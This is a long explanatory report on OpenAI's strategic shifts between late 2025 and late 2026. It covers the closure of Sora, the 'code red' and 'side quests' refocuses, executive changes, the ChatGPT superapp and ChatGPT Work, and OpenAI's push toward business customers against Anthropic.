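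PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) and Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) both repeat a much higher figure of $15 million a day as an actual cost. The figure comes from an estimate that Forbes published in autumn 2025 and Futurism summarised. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI roughly $1.30. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day, or 11 to 12 per user if Sora had one million users.

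The Forbes figure was an outside estimate of the cost of making videos in the app's busiest weeks, before subtracting any income. At the same $1.30 per clip, $1 million would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one or two a day for each of 500,000 users. Fewer users and tighter limits could explain much of the gap between the two figures. The lower figure is a better guide to what OpenAI's executives faced in March, although it depends on a single source.

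### The loss or the chips?

A loss of $1 million a day does not explain the closure on its own. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that on the day OpenAI announced the decision, it also said it was raising another $10 billion, which took its latest funding round above $120 billion. OpenAI also gave up Disney's planned investment, which alone would have covered more than two and a half years of Sora's losses.

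OpenAI pays for chips under long cloud contracts whichever product uses them, so closing Sora would not necessarily have saved the full $1 million a day either. The benefit depends on what the chips can earn elsewhere. Suppose Sora's chips cost $1 million a day and Sora earns almost nothing. If coding customers would pay $1.5 million a day for work done on the same chips, switching the chips to coding would leave OpenAI about $1.5 million a day better off, turning a daily loss of about $1 million into a profit of $500,000.

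Several sources give roughly the same explanation, that OpenAI needed the computing power for other work. According to Jin and Toonkel, OpenAI was weeks from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed compute for the coding and business products that would run on it. A company spokeswoman told them that OpenAI was assigning compute to whatever produced the most long-term economic value. A separate source told Reuters that Sora had left other teams short of computing power. Friar gave the same reason in April, and Peebles had warned about the chip shortage five months before the closure.

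The cost of training future models may have influenced the decision as much as the app did. OpenAI's video researchers were about to start training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but the company cancelled the work after calculating the cost. Video models are far more expensive to train than language models because they have to learn how whole scenes move. A large training run can occupy many chips for weeks before the model brings in any revenue. As the app's audience shrank, OpenAI had fewer clips to generate, but this did not reduce the cost of training the next model.

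The chip explanation also suits OpenAI, since it makes the closure look like a sensible trade-off rather than a failed product. OpenAI has not published how many chips Sora used, so outsiders cannot check how much capacity the closure freed. But the cancelled training run and Peebles's early warning suggest that OpenAI did not invent the shortage in March as an excuse.

### Did users, copyright, rivals or the IPO matter more?

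Weak retention explains why Sora had few defenders when executives looked for products to cut, but not why OpenAI abandoned video altogether. The company first planned to close the app but keep selling video through ChatGPT, which already had a far larger audience, so the plan didn't depend on Sora's users. It would still have required the chips used to generate video.

Trouble over copyright and deepfakes was most visible in October 2025, when OpenAI tightened its rules in response. By March 2026 it had an agreement with one of the world's most protective rights holders. OpenAI also closed the developer service, even though it rejected copyrighted characters and did not generate real people. Other platforms have survived similar problems. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compared Sora with early YouTube, which was full of infringing videos until it began checking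 every upload in response to a lawsuit.

Concern about OpenAI's reputation is harder to rule out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* lists among the app's problems a growing internal worry that low-quality videos would harm the brand. That worry would have mattered more as OpenAI tried to win over employers. But if OpenAI had been concerned only about its brand, it could have closed the public feed and kept the version it was testing with Disney.

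Sora's competition had also grown stronger. Sacra argues that ByteDance's Seedance, Google's Veo and Kuaishou's Kling had all overtaken it before March. Those companies run TikTok, YouTube and Kwai respectively, which give them new footage and data on what people watch, whereas OpenAI had to obtain material through deals with companies such as Disney and the picture agency Shutterstock. People who made a good Sora clip also tended to post it on Instagram or TikTok, where the large audiences were, so they had little reason to return to OpenAI's feed.

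These disadvantages would have made the next video model a worse investment, so they may have contributed to its cancellation. But Sacra's argument is an outside analysis. Of OpenAI's competitors, Jin and Toonkel's sources connected Anthropic most closely with the decision, and Anthropic had no video generator. OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic's coding tools, and Simo had told staff earlier that month to avoid "side quests".

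Fortune (2026) described the closure as part of an effort to contain spending before a possible IPO, and Jin and Toonkel reported that executives looked at Sora more critically as the listing approached. Sora accounted for less than 1% of the projected cash burn, so closing it would barely change the accounts that investors saw. The IPO more likely affected the timing, by making executives justify projects they might otherwise have left alone for another year.

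### What happened to the team and the model

OpenAI kept the research behind Sora when it dropped the products. A spokesperson told Axios in March that the team would continue to work on "world simulation", now to improve robots. A world simulator predicts how a scene will change, such as what happens to a glass pushed towards the edge of a table. A robot could use such predictions to practise a task without damaging real objects. In OpenAI's launch post for Sora 2, the team had already called such simulation critical for training AI that understands the physical world. Altman told staff that robotics was one of the company's longer-term bets.

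Peebles did not stay at OpenAI to lead that work. By September 2026 he was starting a video company with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. The founders wanted to train their own models and sell to filmmakers. Investors had become interested in AI video again by then, and The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described the field as "enjoying a quiet renaissance".

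In October OpenAI was negotiating to let Peebles's start-up adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it in return for shares in the start-up, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Such a deal would be hard to explain if OpenAI had closed Sora because it considered the technology worthless or too legally risky. It would make sense if chips were the main obstacle, provided that the start-up ran the model on its own computing capacity. As of 13 October neither company had commented, and they had not settled whether the start-up would receive Sora's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model independently.

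## What made OpenAI narrow its focus between December 2025 and April 2026?

OpenAI narrowed its work twice in these months, each time in response to a different rival. In December 2025 Altman moved resources to ChatGPT because Google was catching up with it. In March 2026 he and Simo turned the company towards coding and business customers, where Anthropic was ahead, and began to close products, including Sora.

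### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released its Gemini 3 model in mid-November 2025 and put it into Search and other products the same day. Later that month Altman warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds". On 1 December he declared a "code red" in a second memo, writing that "we are at a critical time for ChatGPT". The Information was the first to report the memo, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

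ChatGPT was still much larger than Gemini. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. The real gap was wider than these figures suggest, because monthly counts include people who don't use an app every week. But the trend favoured Google. Gemini had 450 million monthly users in July, and Similarweb's preliminary estimates for November showed visits to its website rising 14.3% in a month, to 1.35 billion. Visits to ChatGPT slipped to 5.84 billion, the second monthly fall of the year. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025), the fullest account of the episode, includes both sets of figures.

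Google also had nine products with more than a billion users each, so it could put Gemini in front of people who had never looked for a chatbot. It credited part of Gemini 3's improvement to pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Many in the industry had thought pre-training could bring little further improvement. Kahn and colleagues reported rumours that several of OpenAI's own large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than the old ones. If the rumours were true, OpenAI could not quickly copy what Google had done.

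Altman's "code red" priorities all concerned whether ordinary people liked using ChatGPT. He told staff to work first on personalising ChatGPT for each user, on image generation, and on speed and reliability, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). He also wanted OpenAI to make "better use of user signals" and to lead LM Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

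To make room, Altman postponed advertising, agents for shopping and health, and the Pulse assistant, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. OpenAI had been counting on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030, so Altman was willing to delay income to protect ChatGPT's audience.

It is less certain that Altman paused Sora. AIChief's *Sam Altman pauses OpenAI projects to strengthen ChatGPT* (2025), a short summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes an instruction to stop work on Sora for eight weeks, but Tangermann wrote only that a pause was possible. OpenAI announced its three-year agreement with Disney in the second week of the code red, so any pause was not a step towards closing the app.

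### An alarm with an end date

OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January with a second big product release. Altman said code reds usually lasted six or eight weeks, Windows Central reported. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had declared them before whenever it wanted everyone to concentrate on one topic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). OpenAI had declared earlier ones in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

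The code red contributed little to the first releases that followed it. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a new image model five days later, but Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months and that the alarm had only helped by bringing extra people and attention. Only ten days after the memo, Altman said on CNBC that Gemini 3 had "had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared", according to Keegan's *Altman*. He was appearing with the chief executive of Disney, a new investor, so he had an obvious reason to sound calm.

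Lightcap, then chief operating officer, welcomed the "code red". "For a company that's doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing," he said at a conference on 9 December. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to* that he also described a gap in OpenAI's products for businesses. The company offered ChatGPT for individual employees and direct access to its models for developers, but too little in between, such as a coding assistant that an employee directs and that can access the employer's code. Anthropic's Claude Code was already popular with programmers.

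Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated late in 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed the estimate and noted that Menlo had invested in Anthropic. Even allowing generously for bias, Anthropic's lead in business was public, so OpenAI knew about its own problem there when Altman chose to make ChatGPT the priority.

### Simo's "side quests" speech

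OpenAI began its next round of cuts before announcing it. In early March 2026, The Information reported that the company had retreated from its plan to let people buy goods directly in ChatGPT. Simo addressed the whole staff in the week of 9 March, and accounts of the meeting reached the press on 16 March.

"We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to the Wall Street Journal. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said the company had to "nail productivity", above all for businesses. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* also quotes her as saying "we are very much acting as if it's a code red". Altman and Chen were still reviewing what to drop, and leaders expected to tell staff in the following weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*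 (2026).

Meanwhile, journalists made their own lists. Tech Brew (2026) included Sora, Atlas, the shopping tools and ChatGPT Health, and added humanoid robots with a question mark. Altman quickly denied a rumour that the hardware work was next.

Simo planned to turn ChatGPT's existing users into "high-compute users" by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool", according to a partial transcript obtained by CNBC and cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*. This is an odd plan for a company short of chips unless the heavy users pay, as employers do when their staff run agents.

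Current and former OpenAI employees gave the Wall Street Journal another reason for the change: the strategy was hard to follow, and managers moved compute between teams at short notice. Altman had compared the 2025 launches to "betting on a series of startups" inside the company. The Sora group was part of the research department although it ran one of the company's best-known products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), which summarises the Journal's reports, an agent mode launched in 2025 had lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for.

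Codex, by contrast, was growing fast. Simo wrote on X that it had more than two million weekly users, roughly four times as many as in January. Two million was only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's audience, but OpenAI was reorganising around Codex because its users were the kind of customer Simo wanted.

### From the desktop merger to the April interviews

On 19 March the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into a single desktop app. Simo had told staff in a memo that spreading the company across too many apps had slowed it down. She confirmed the plan on X and attributed it to success as much as to fear of a rival, saying that when new bets start to work, "like we're seeing now with Codex", a company should double down on them.

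The cuts followed on Tuesday 24 March, when Altman announced Sora's closure in a memo to staff, writing that "things are moving faster than many of us expected." The week before, the press was still reporting a plan to move video into ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also said publicly that its shopping features would help people browse products instead of handling their purchases. Employees widely expected Sora to be the first of several closures, according to The Information, as quoted in Parekh's *AI*.

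Days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved erotica in ChatGPT indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. On 31 March the company closed a $122 billion funding round. In its announcement OpenAI (2026) called ChatGPT's reach among consumers "a powerful distribution channel into the workplace". Altman had treated that audience four months earlier as something to defend for its own sake, but the company was now presenting it to investors as a way to reach employers.

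In April, OpenAI's executives argued publicly for a strategy that had until then come out mostly through leaks. Brockman said in a podcast interview that the company had two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can "solve hard problems for you". In the transcript published by Versolexis, he adds that "we are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things". A personal assistant is for consumers as well as businesses, so his priorities were less of a break with consumers than Simo's speech. He also gave a technical reason for dropping video. He told Big Technology that the long debate over how far text models could go was settled, and that they would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as people.

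Dresser set out the business strategy in her note of 8 April. A week later, Friar told O'Brien that giving up Sora was "a little heartbreaking" but that it was "not the main event right now". Altman and Brockman gave a joint interview on 21 April. Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026) described the interview as covering why OpenAI cut Sora and abandoned its planned social network.

### One refocus or two?

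The changes in December and March can reasonably be seen as a single refocus. In December, Altman named Anthropic as well as Google, according to MacRumors, and Lightcap was already talking about business customers. Both times, OpenAI had more projects than its people and chips could support. Simo compared March to a code red.

The reporting fits two separate efforts better than a single one. Gemini 3 prompted the December memo, and Altman responded by trying to make ChatGPT more pleasant and more popular. In March, the Wall Street Journal's sources named Anthropic as the immediate cause, and Simo responded by trying to sell more to employers for work use. Altman had set an end date for the first effort, but nobody set one for the second, and OpenAI dismantled teams and products to carry it out.

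OpenAI's shift on agents between December and April was smaller than it looks. The company delayed agents in December and had made them central by April, but the delayed agents named in reports of the memo were for shopping and health, and Kahn and colleagues wrote that the delay affected agents less than advertising or e-commerce. Codex kept growing throughout.

OpenAI seems to have responded to whichever rival was gaining most noticeably at the time. If it changed its target within four months, the December memo cannot have been the first step of a plan that it completed in April. A more favourable explanation, which Altman's remark on CNBC supports, is that the code red worked, or that Gemini turned out to be less dangerous than it looked, and OpenAI moved on to its next problem. But Anthropic's lead in business was already known in December, and OpenAI did not reorganise around it until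 March. Between those months, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, became hugely popular, and Codex showed that OpenAI could compete.

The code red may also have made the second round necessary. Altman postponed projects but cancelled none, so the same projects still needed chips when the eight weeks ended. The shopping team was hit hardest, with its work delayed in December and then scaled back by early March. If Altman had also closed products during the code red, Simo would have had fewer side quests to criticize.

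### Which plans survived

O'Brien contrasted OpenAI in April 2026 with the company in late 2025, when Altman was promoting the Disney partnership, preparing to sell advertising and raising the idea of erotica for adults. Of the three, OpenAI kept only advertising.

| Plan in late 2025 | During the code red | End of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disney characters in Sora | Agreement announced | Dropped |
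| Advertising in ChatGPT | Postponed | Survived, in testing |
| Erotica for verified adults | Due in December, not released | Shelved |
| Buying goods inside ChatGPT | Expansion postponed | Cut back to browsing products |
| Hardware device | No reported delay | Survived, in development |

The December memo was a poor guide to which projects would last. Altman postponed advertising and then went ahead with it, while the Disney agreement, which he celebrated during the code red, ended in under four months. Unlike Sora, advertising earns money from conversations that OpenAI is already paying to run. Axios thought OpenAI was testing ads to impress potential investors. If so, ads suited a company preparing for an IPO, even though they had nothing to do with coding or office work.

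OpenAI kept the parts of its consumer business that might pay for themselves and gave up those that used a lot of compute for little income, so "from consumers to businesses" is too simple a description of the changes that spring. Erotica was an exception, because OpenAI gave it up even though it would have needed little compute.

### Who ran the products, and who left

Brockman began to take over OpenAI's products before Simo stopped work because of illness. Under the plan reported on 19 March, he would temporarily lead the merger of the desktop apps while Simo handled the new app's distribution. On 24 March, Altman renamed Simo's organisation "AGI Deployment".

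On 3 April Simo told staff that she was taking "several weeks" of medical leave after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition she had spoken about publicly. She wrote that she had put off tests and treatments throughout her time at OpenAI and had "pushed a little too far". Brockman took charge of the whole product organisation. Axios reported that Friar, Dresser and chief strategy officer Jason Kwon divided the business side among themselves.

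Lightcap gave up the chief operating officer's job in the same reshuffle and moved to special projects, reporting to Altman. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that one of these projects was a possible joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down to recover from cancer. Illness therefore explains two of that day's changes, and the push for business customers explains at least part of Lightcap's move.

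Three more executives announced their departures on Friday 17 April:

- Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer, ran OpenAI for Science. The company was breaking up his group and moving its work into the teams for models, products and infrastructure, a spokesperson said in a statement reported by Quartz (2026). Prism, the research tool his team had built, went to the Codex team.
- Bill Peebles had led Sora. He announced his exit on X, 24 days after OpenAI gave notice that it would close the app.
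- Srinivas Narayanan was chief technology officer for business applications. He told colleagues that he wanted to spend time with his family.

Quartz presented the three exits together, as part of OpenAI's closing of side projects. That explanation fits Weil and Peebles, who had both lost the projects they ran, but not Narayanan, who worked on the products that OpenAI wanted to expand. The Wired report *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* treated Peebles's and Narayanan's departures as unrelated to Weil's.

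Simo's medical leave, planned for several weeks, lasted three months, and in July she gave up her full-time role because recovery would take much longer than she had expected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). Brockman, Friar and Kwon divided her duties permanently. Dresser, the executive in charge of revenue, now reported to Brockman, according to eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Brockman's role, which had begun in March as temporary cover for one desktop app, now included both products and sales.

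## What is the superapp, and did it work?

OpenAI released the superapp on 9 July 2026 as a new ChatGPT desktop app, together with its office agent, ChatGPT Work. By the end of September more than 35 million people a week were using Work or Codex, up from about five million Codex users at the launch. OpenAI has made less progress on the original aim of simplifying its products, and in December it was still joining parts of the app together.

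### Why OpenAI merged its apps

In March 2026 a ChatGPT user on a Mac might have had three OpenAI programs installed: ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas. In her memo that month, Simo blamed the number of separate apps for slowing the company down and "making it harder to hit the quality bar we want", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (2026). Three apps need three sets of engineers to handle files, logins and links to other services, and improving one app doesn't improve the other two. Users also had to work out which app suited which job, and move text and files between them.

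OpenAI also had a technical reason for building the superapp. In *Introducing the Codex app* (2026), it said it had built Codex on the premise that "everything is controlled by code". If that is right, an agent that writes code well can also fill in spreadsheets, make slides and move files. Thibault Sottiaux, who ran Codex and later OpenAI's core products, told Wired that building the superapp mostly meant turning Codex into a general-purpose agent and then merging it into ChatGPT. According to *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet*, the agent might write a program or search the web to complete a request, but the user would see only the request and the result.

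### One office task, three functions

Suppose a finance analyst has to explain why the marketing department overspent in October. The analyst describes the job in ordinary language, and ChatGPT asks in the chat whether agency fees count as marketing. The agent then opens the built-in browser and uses the analyst's account on an advertising company's website to download 60 invoices. It writes a short program to match the invoices to 1,400 lines in the employer's ledger.

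The department had a budget of $200,000 and spent $236,000, so it was $36,000, or 18%, over. The program traces $24,000 of that to a September invoice that arrived late and $12,000 to higher advertising prices. The agent puts the result into a spreadsheet and three slides, then waits for the analyst's approval before emailing them.

None of the three functions could have finished this job alone. A chatbot can explain what a budget overrun is, but it doesn't have the invoices. A browsing agent can fetch them, but language models add up hundreds of figures less reliably than a program does. A coding agent can do the sums only after somebody has downloaded the files.

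Joining the steps also makes mistakes harder to spot. If the agent misreads an invoice, the wrong figure ends up on a tidy slide, and the analyst may check only the slide.

### From a coding app to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released the Codex app for Mac on 2 February 2026 and for Windows on 4 March. Programmers could already use Codex in a text terminal, in their code editors and on the web. The app let them supervise several agents at once, each working on its own copy of the code so that the agents did not overwrite one another's changes. It also let programmers schedule repeated jobs and review the results later.

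The app was easier to use than earlier versions of Codex, which could widen its appeal beyond software engineers (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). Anthropic had released its rival agent, Cowork, in January.

On 16 April OpenAI updated Codex so that it could operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking and typing with its own cursor. This let the agent work in programs that have no direct connection to other software. Several agents could do this on one Mac while its owner used other apps. The update also added a preview of a memory feature and more than 90 plugins, which connect Codex to outside services.

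The browser in the April app was still too limited to replace Atlas. Developers could use it to comment on web pages they were building on their own machines, and OpenAI planned to add control of the wider web later, according to its *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). Sottiaux told reporters that this release was for developers and that "We're building the super app out in the open," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's latest Codex update builds the groundwork for its upcoming super app*.

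The plan grew between March and June. In March, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reworks Product Strategy Around New Desktop Super App* reported that the mobile app was expected to stay as it was. In June, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed current and former employees, that OpenAI would redesign ChatGPT's website and mobile app within weeks and add coding tools, image generation and partners' apps (summarised in Goria, 2026, *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*).

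One senior employee told the newspaper that "Chat is dead." Sottiaux, speaking on the record, described a personal agent that would help people at work and in private life. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's planned 'superapp' gets closer as one employee says 'chat is dead'*, called the project "a packaging and revenue play" that could lead free users to products they would pay for. The packaging description fits, since Codex already had most of the necessary abilities by April. But packaging mattered because OpenAI's earlier agent mode had confused users.

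OpenAI released ChatGPT Work on 9 July along with a new model, GPT-5.6. It splits a large task into smaller steps, works on them for hours if necessary, and produces documents, spreadsheets, slides and small websites. Users can connect it to services such as Slack and Google Drive, and ask it to repeat a job every week or whenever a certain event occurs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reports that the company's finance team cut month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours, but does not state how long staff spent checking the results.

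### Who could use each part

| Part | Where it ran | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Codex app, February | Mac, then Windows from March | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu; Free and Go for a limited time |
| Computer control, April | Mac, outside the EU and UK at first | Codex app users signed in with ChatGPT |
| Merged desktop app, July | Mac and Windows | Every plan, including Free |
| ChatGPT Work outside the desktop app, July | Web and mobile | Pro, Enterprise and Edu first, then Plus and Business |
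| Joint Chat and Work, November | ChatGPT | A small group of Pro subscribers |

Go is the cheapest paid plan, and Edu is for schools and universities. OpenAI let free users try Work, but only in the desktop app. Free users who used ChatGPT only on a phone saw little change in July.

The merger was also less complete than the word "superapp" suggests. Users choose ChatGPT or Codex from a menu, and within ChatGPT they choose Chat or Work. Codex keeps a separate history. The previous desktop app remained available as ChatGPT Classic, with new models and security fixes but not all the new agent features, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*.

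### Is it a superapp in the Asian sense?

The word "superapp" usually refers to apps such as China's WeChat, which people use to message friends and pay bills. They can also order a taxi or buy from a shop through small programs that other companies run inside the app. WeChat is hard to leave because a user's friends, money and favourite shops are all in one place.

OpenAI's app combines tools for completing tasks. Its links to Canva and Booking.com most resemble WeChat, because they let a user reach another company's service without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI extended this on 29 September by inviting developers to launch "native experiences" inside ChatGPT, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). By October people could also use their ChatGPT accounts to sign in to some outside applications.

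Payments are the main difference. OpenAI had scaled back its plan for purchases inside ChatGPT by March. The marketplace it announced for large companies in September has no self-service checkout either. Customers sign a contract with the software's maker, which bills them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). ChatGPT's users also don't depend on it to reach their friends. Someone who switches to Claude or Gemini loses some history and settings, a much smaller loss than leaving WeChat would be in China.

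### How people received it

Early reviewers liked computer control best. Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) called it the most interesting part of the April update. MacStories' *OpenAI Unveils Codex “Superapp” Update with Computer Use* called OpenAI's demonstration impressive, although the writer had not yet tried the features. In July, Barlow (2026) gave ChatGPT Work a set of household chores for *I tried using ChatGPT Work to run my life*, and the headline said it had handled them "like a pro".

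The angriest response came in November, over usage limits. *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* (Mangalam, 2026) reported that OpenAI had told subscribers early that month it would combine Chat and Work, so that they could ask questions and hand over tasks without changing tabs. The two modes would also share one usage allowance. OpenAI began the change with a small group of Pro subscribers on 24 November and planned a wider release in December. Anthropic had put Claude and Cowork into one interface in September, according to *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，重度用户或更快耗尽使用额度* (凤凰网, 2026).

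Until then, a subscriber who had used up the Codex allowance could still paste code into a chat and ask an advanced model about it. Under the new rules, advanced chats, Work tasks and Codex jobs on the Plus, Pro and Business plans all share one token allowance. Only Instant, the fast model for simple chats, doesn't count toward it. A single agent task can use a great deal of the allowance. In OpenAI's February demonstration, Codex used more than seven million tokens to build a racing game.

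According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter*, a spokesperson said most subscribers would not run out of usage more often, but a small share of the heaviest users might. Some customers threatened to cancel, and TechRadar took the title of its article, *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, from the complaints.

The timing made things worse, because OpenAI had just fixed a billing error that gave subscribers extra use. After the fix, they reached their limits 40% faster with GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster with GPT-6.2 Sol. 虎嗅网's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, also estimates that a subscriber on the $200 Pro plan could use about $14,000 worth of tokens a month at developer prices, and that serving that person might cost OpenAI more than $4,000. If that is roughly right, OpenAI loses about $3,800 a month on such a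 customer. OpenAI wanted people to move from chatting to using agents, but the heaviest users are unprofitable on a flat monthly fee.

### Less fragmentation?

OpenAI did reduce the number of programs by closing Atlas in August and turning the Codex app into the new ChatGPT app through an ordinary update. Soon after launch, it added a menu to switch between ChatGPT and Codex and put Chat and Work conversations in one list. OpenAI (2026) described these changes as "a clearer desktop layout".

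But some of the clutter moved inside the app. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model available in Work and Codex but not in Chat. Companies that had built custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, had to start converting them to plugins because OpenAI was retiring the older format. Within a few weeks that autumn, OpenAI also added voice control for Work, a ChatGPT sidebar for Microsoft Word, shared team tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that answers questions in Slack and Microsoft Teams.

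The Slack and Teams version departs from the idea of a single app by bringing ChatGPT to the places where employees already talk to each other, which is probably sensible for selling to businesses. Half of Simo's complaint was about the effect on OpenAI's engineers, and outsiders can't see whether the merger helped them, although there is no sign of a slowdown in the number of releases.

### Higher quality?

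Quality improved in at least one respect, if OpenAI's description is accurate. OpenAI says Work can continue for hours, whereas Atlas's agent mode tended to stop after a few minutes in an earlier test described in Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). It is hard to credit the merged app with this improvement, because GPT-5.6 came out on the same day and a better model would have improved the old apps too.

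### More paying business users?

The agents gained users quickly. Work and Codex together passed 10 million weekly users less than two weeks after the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that this was OpenAI's own figure and did not count paying seats. At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI put the total above 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI had put both agents in a free app, so an unknown share of the 35 million pay nothing.

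The number of businesses using OpenAI's products rose more slowly, from the 2 million that the Financial Times reported in June to 2.5 million in September. That is growth of 25% in under four months if both figures were counted the same way, but a business with one subscriber may count as much as one with 10,000.

OpenAI's own economists found a larger change in how existing customers worked. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests per active business user grew by a factor of 1.4 between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to the company's most advanced reasoning models grew by a factor of 3.5. The advanced models' share of all requests therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5. This is the kind of heavy use that Simo wanted in March. But the period began almost three months before ChatGPT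 Work existed and included the release of three new model families, so the study can't separate the effect of the superapp from that of better models.

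## Has the turn to business customers worked?

OpenAI met its target for business sales early. Business customers brought in about half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 20% in 2024. The company had expected to reach half by the end of the year. It has not caught up with Anthropic, which took in about $17 billion that quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. OpenAI's business sales grew faster than Anthropic's over the summer, but from a much smaller base, so the gap in dollars widened.

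### Why companies can spend more than subscribers

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month whether she sends ten messages or a thousand, so heavier use raises OpenAI's costs but not its income. A company that pays for what it uses is a better customer because its bill grows as it gives more work to agents.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees with standard ChatGPT seats at $25 each a month, or $2,500 in all. Each employee then starts giving an agent one large coding job every working day, beyond what the seats include. At the October 2026 developer prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, a job with ten million tokens sent and one million returned costs $30. Over 20 working days, the extra use costs 100 × 20 × $30 = $60,000. The firm's monthly bill rises to $62,500, 25 times what it was, with the same number of employees.

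Agents use so many tokens because they call the model repeatedly. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's IPO filing, describes an agent reading a codebase, editing files, running tests and checking its own work. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from customers who paid by usage. The rest came from subscriptions. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which usually means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who had since left, spent nine times as much in total as they had then.

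This kind of income is less secure than it looks. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the customers can leave at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than one quarter's revenue.

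### What OpenAI offered in April 2026

Dresser published her note on 8 April, about 90 days into her job. Customers had told her they were tired of AI tools that don't work together. Her answer for the company as a whole was Frontier, which connects agents to a customer's internal systems and outside data and controls what those agents are allowed to do.

An agent dealing with a supplier's complaint, for example, might need the order system, the contract archive and the accounts. An agent built into one of those programs would see only that program. Frontier is supposed to let one agent work across all three, within limits the company sets. Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as customers.

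OpenAI offered the superapp for individual employees. As an example, Dresser described how OpenAI's own sales team used an agent to research possible customers, score them, email the promising ones and update the sales records.

Connecting agents to a large company's systems takes specialist work, and OpenAI shared it with the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini. Other partners included Databricks and Snowflake, whose software many companies use to store and analyse data. OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, were building what OpenAI called a Stateful Runtime Environment, which lets an agent remember earlier work and keep track of a long task.

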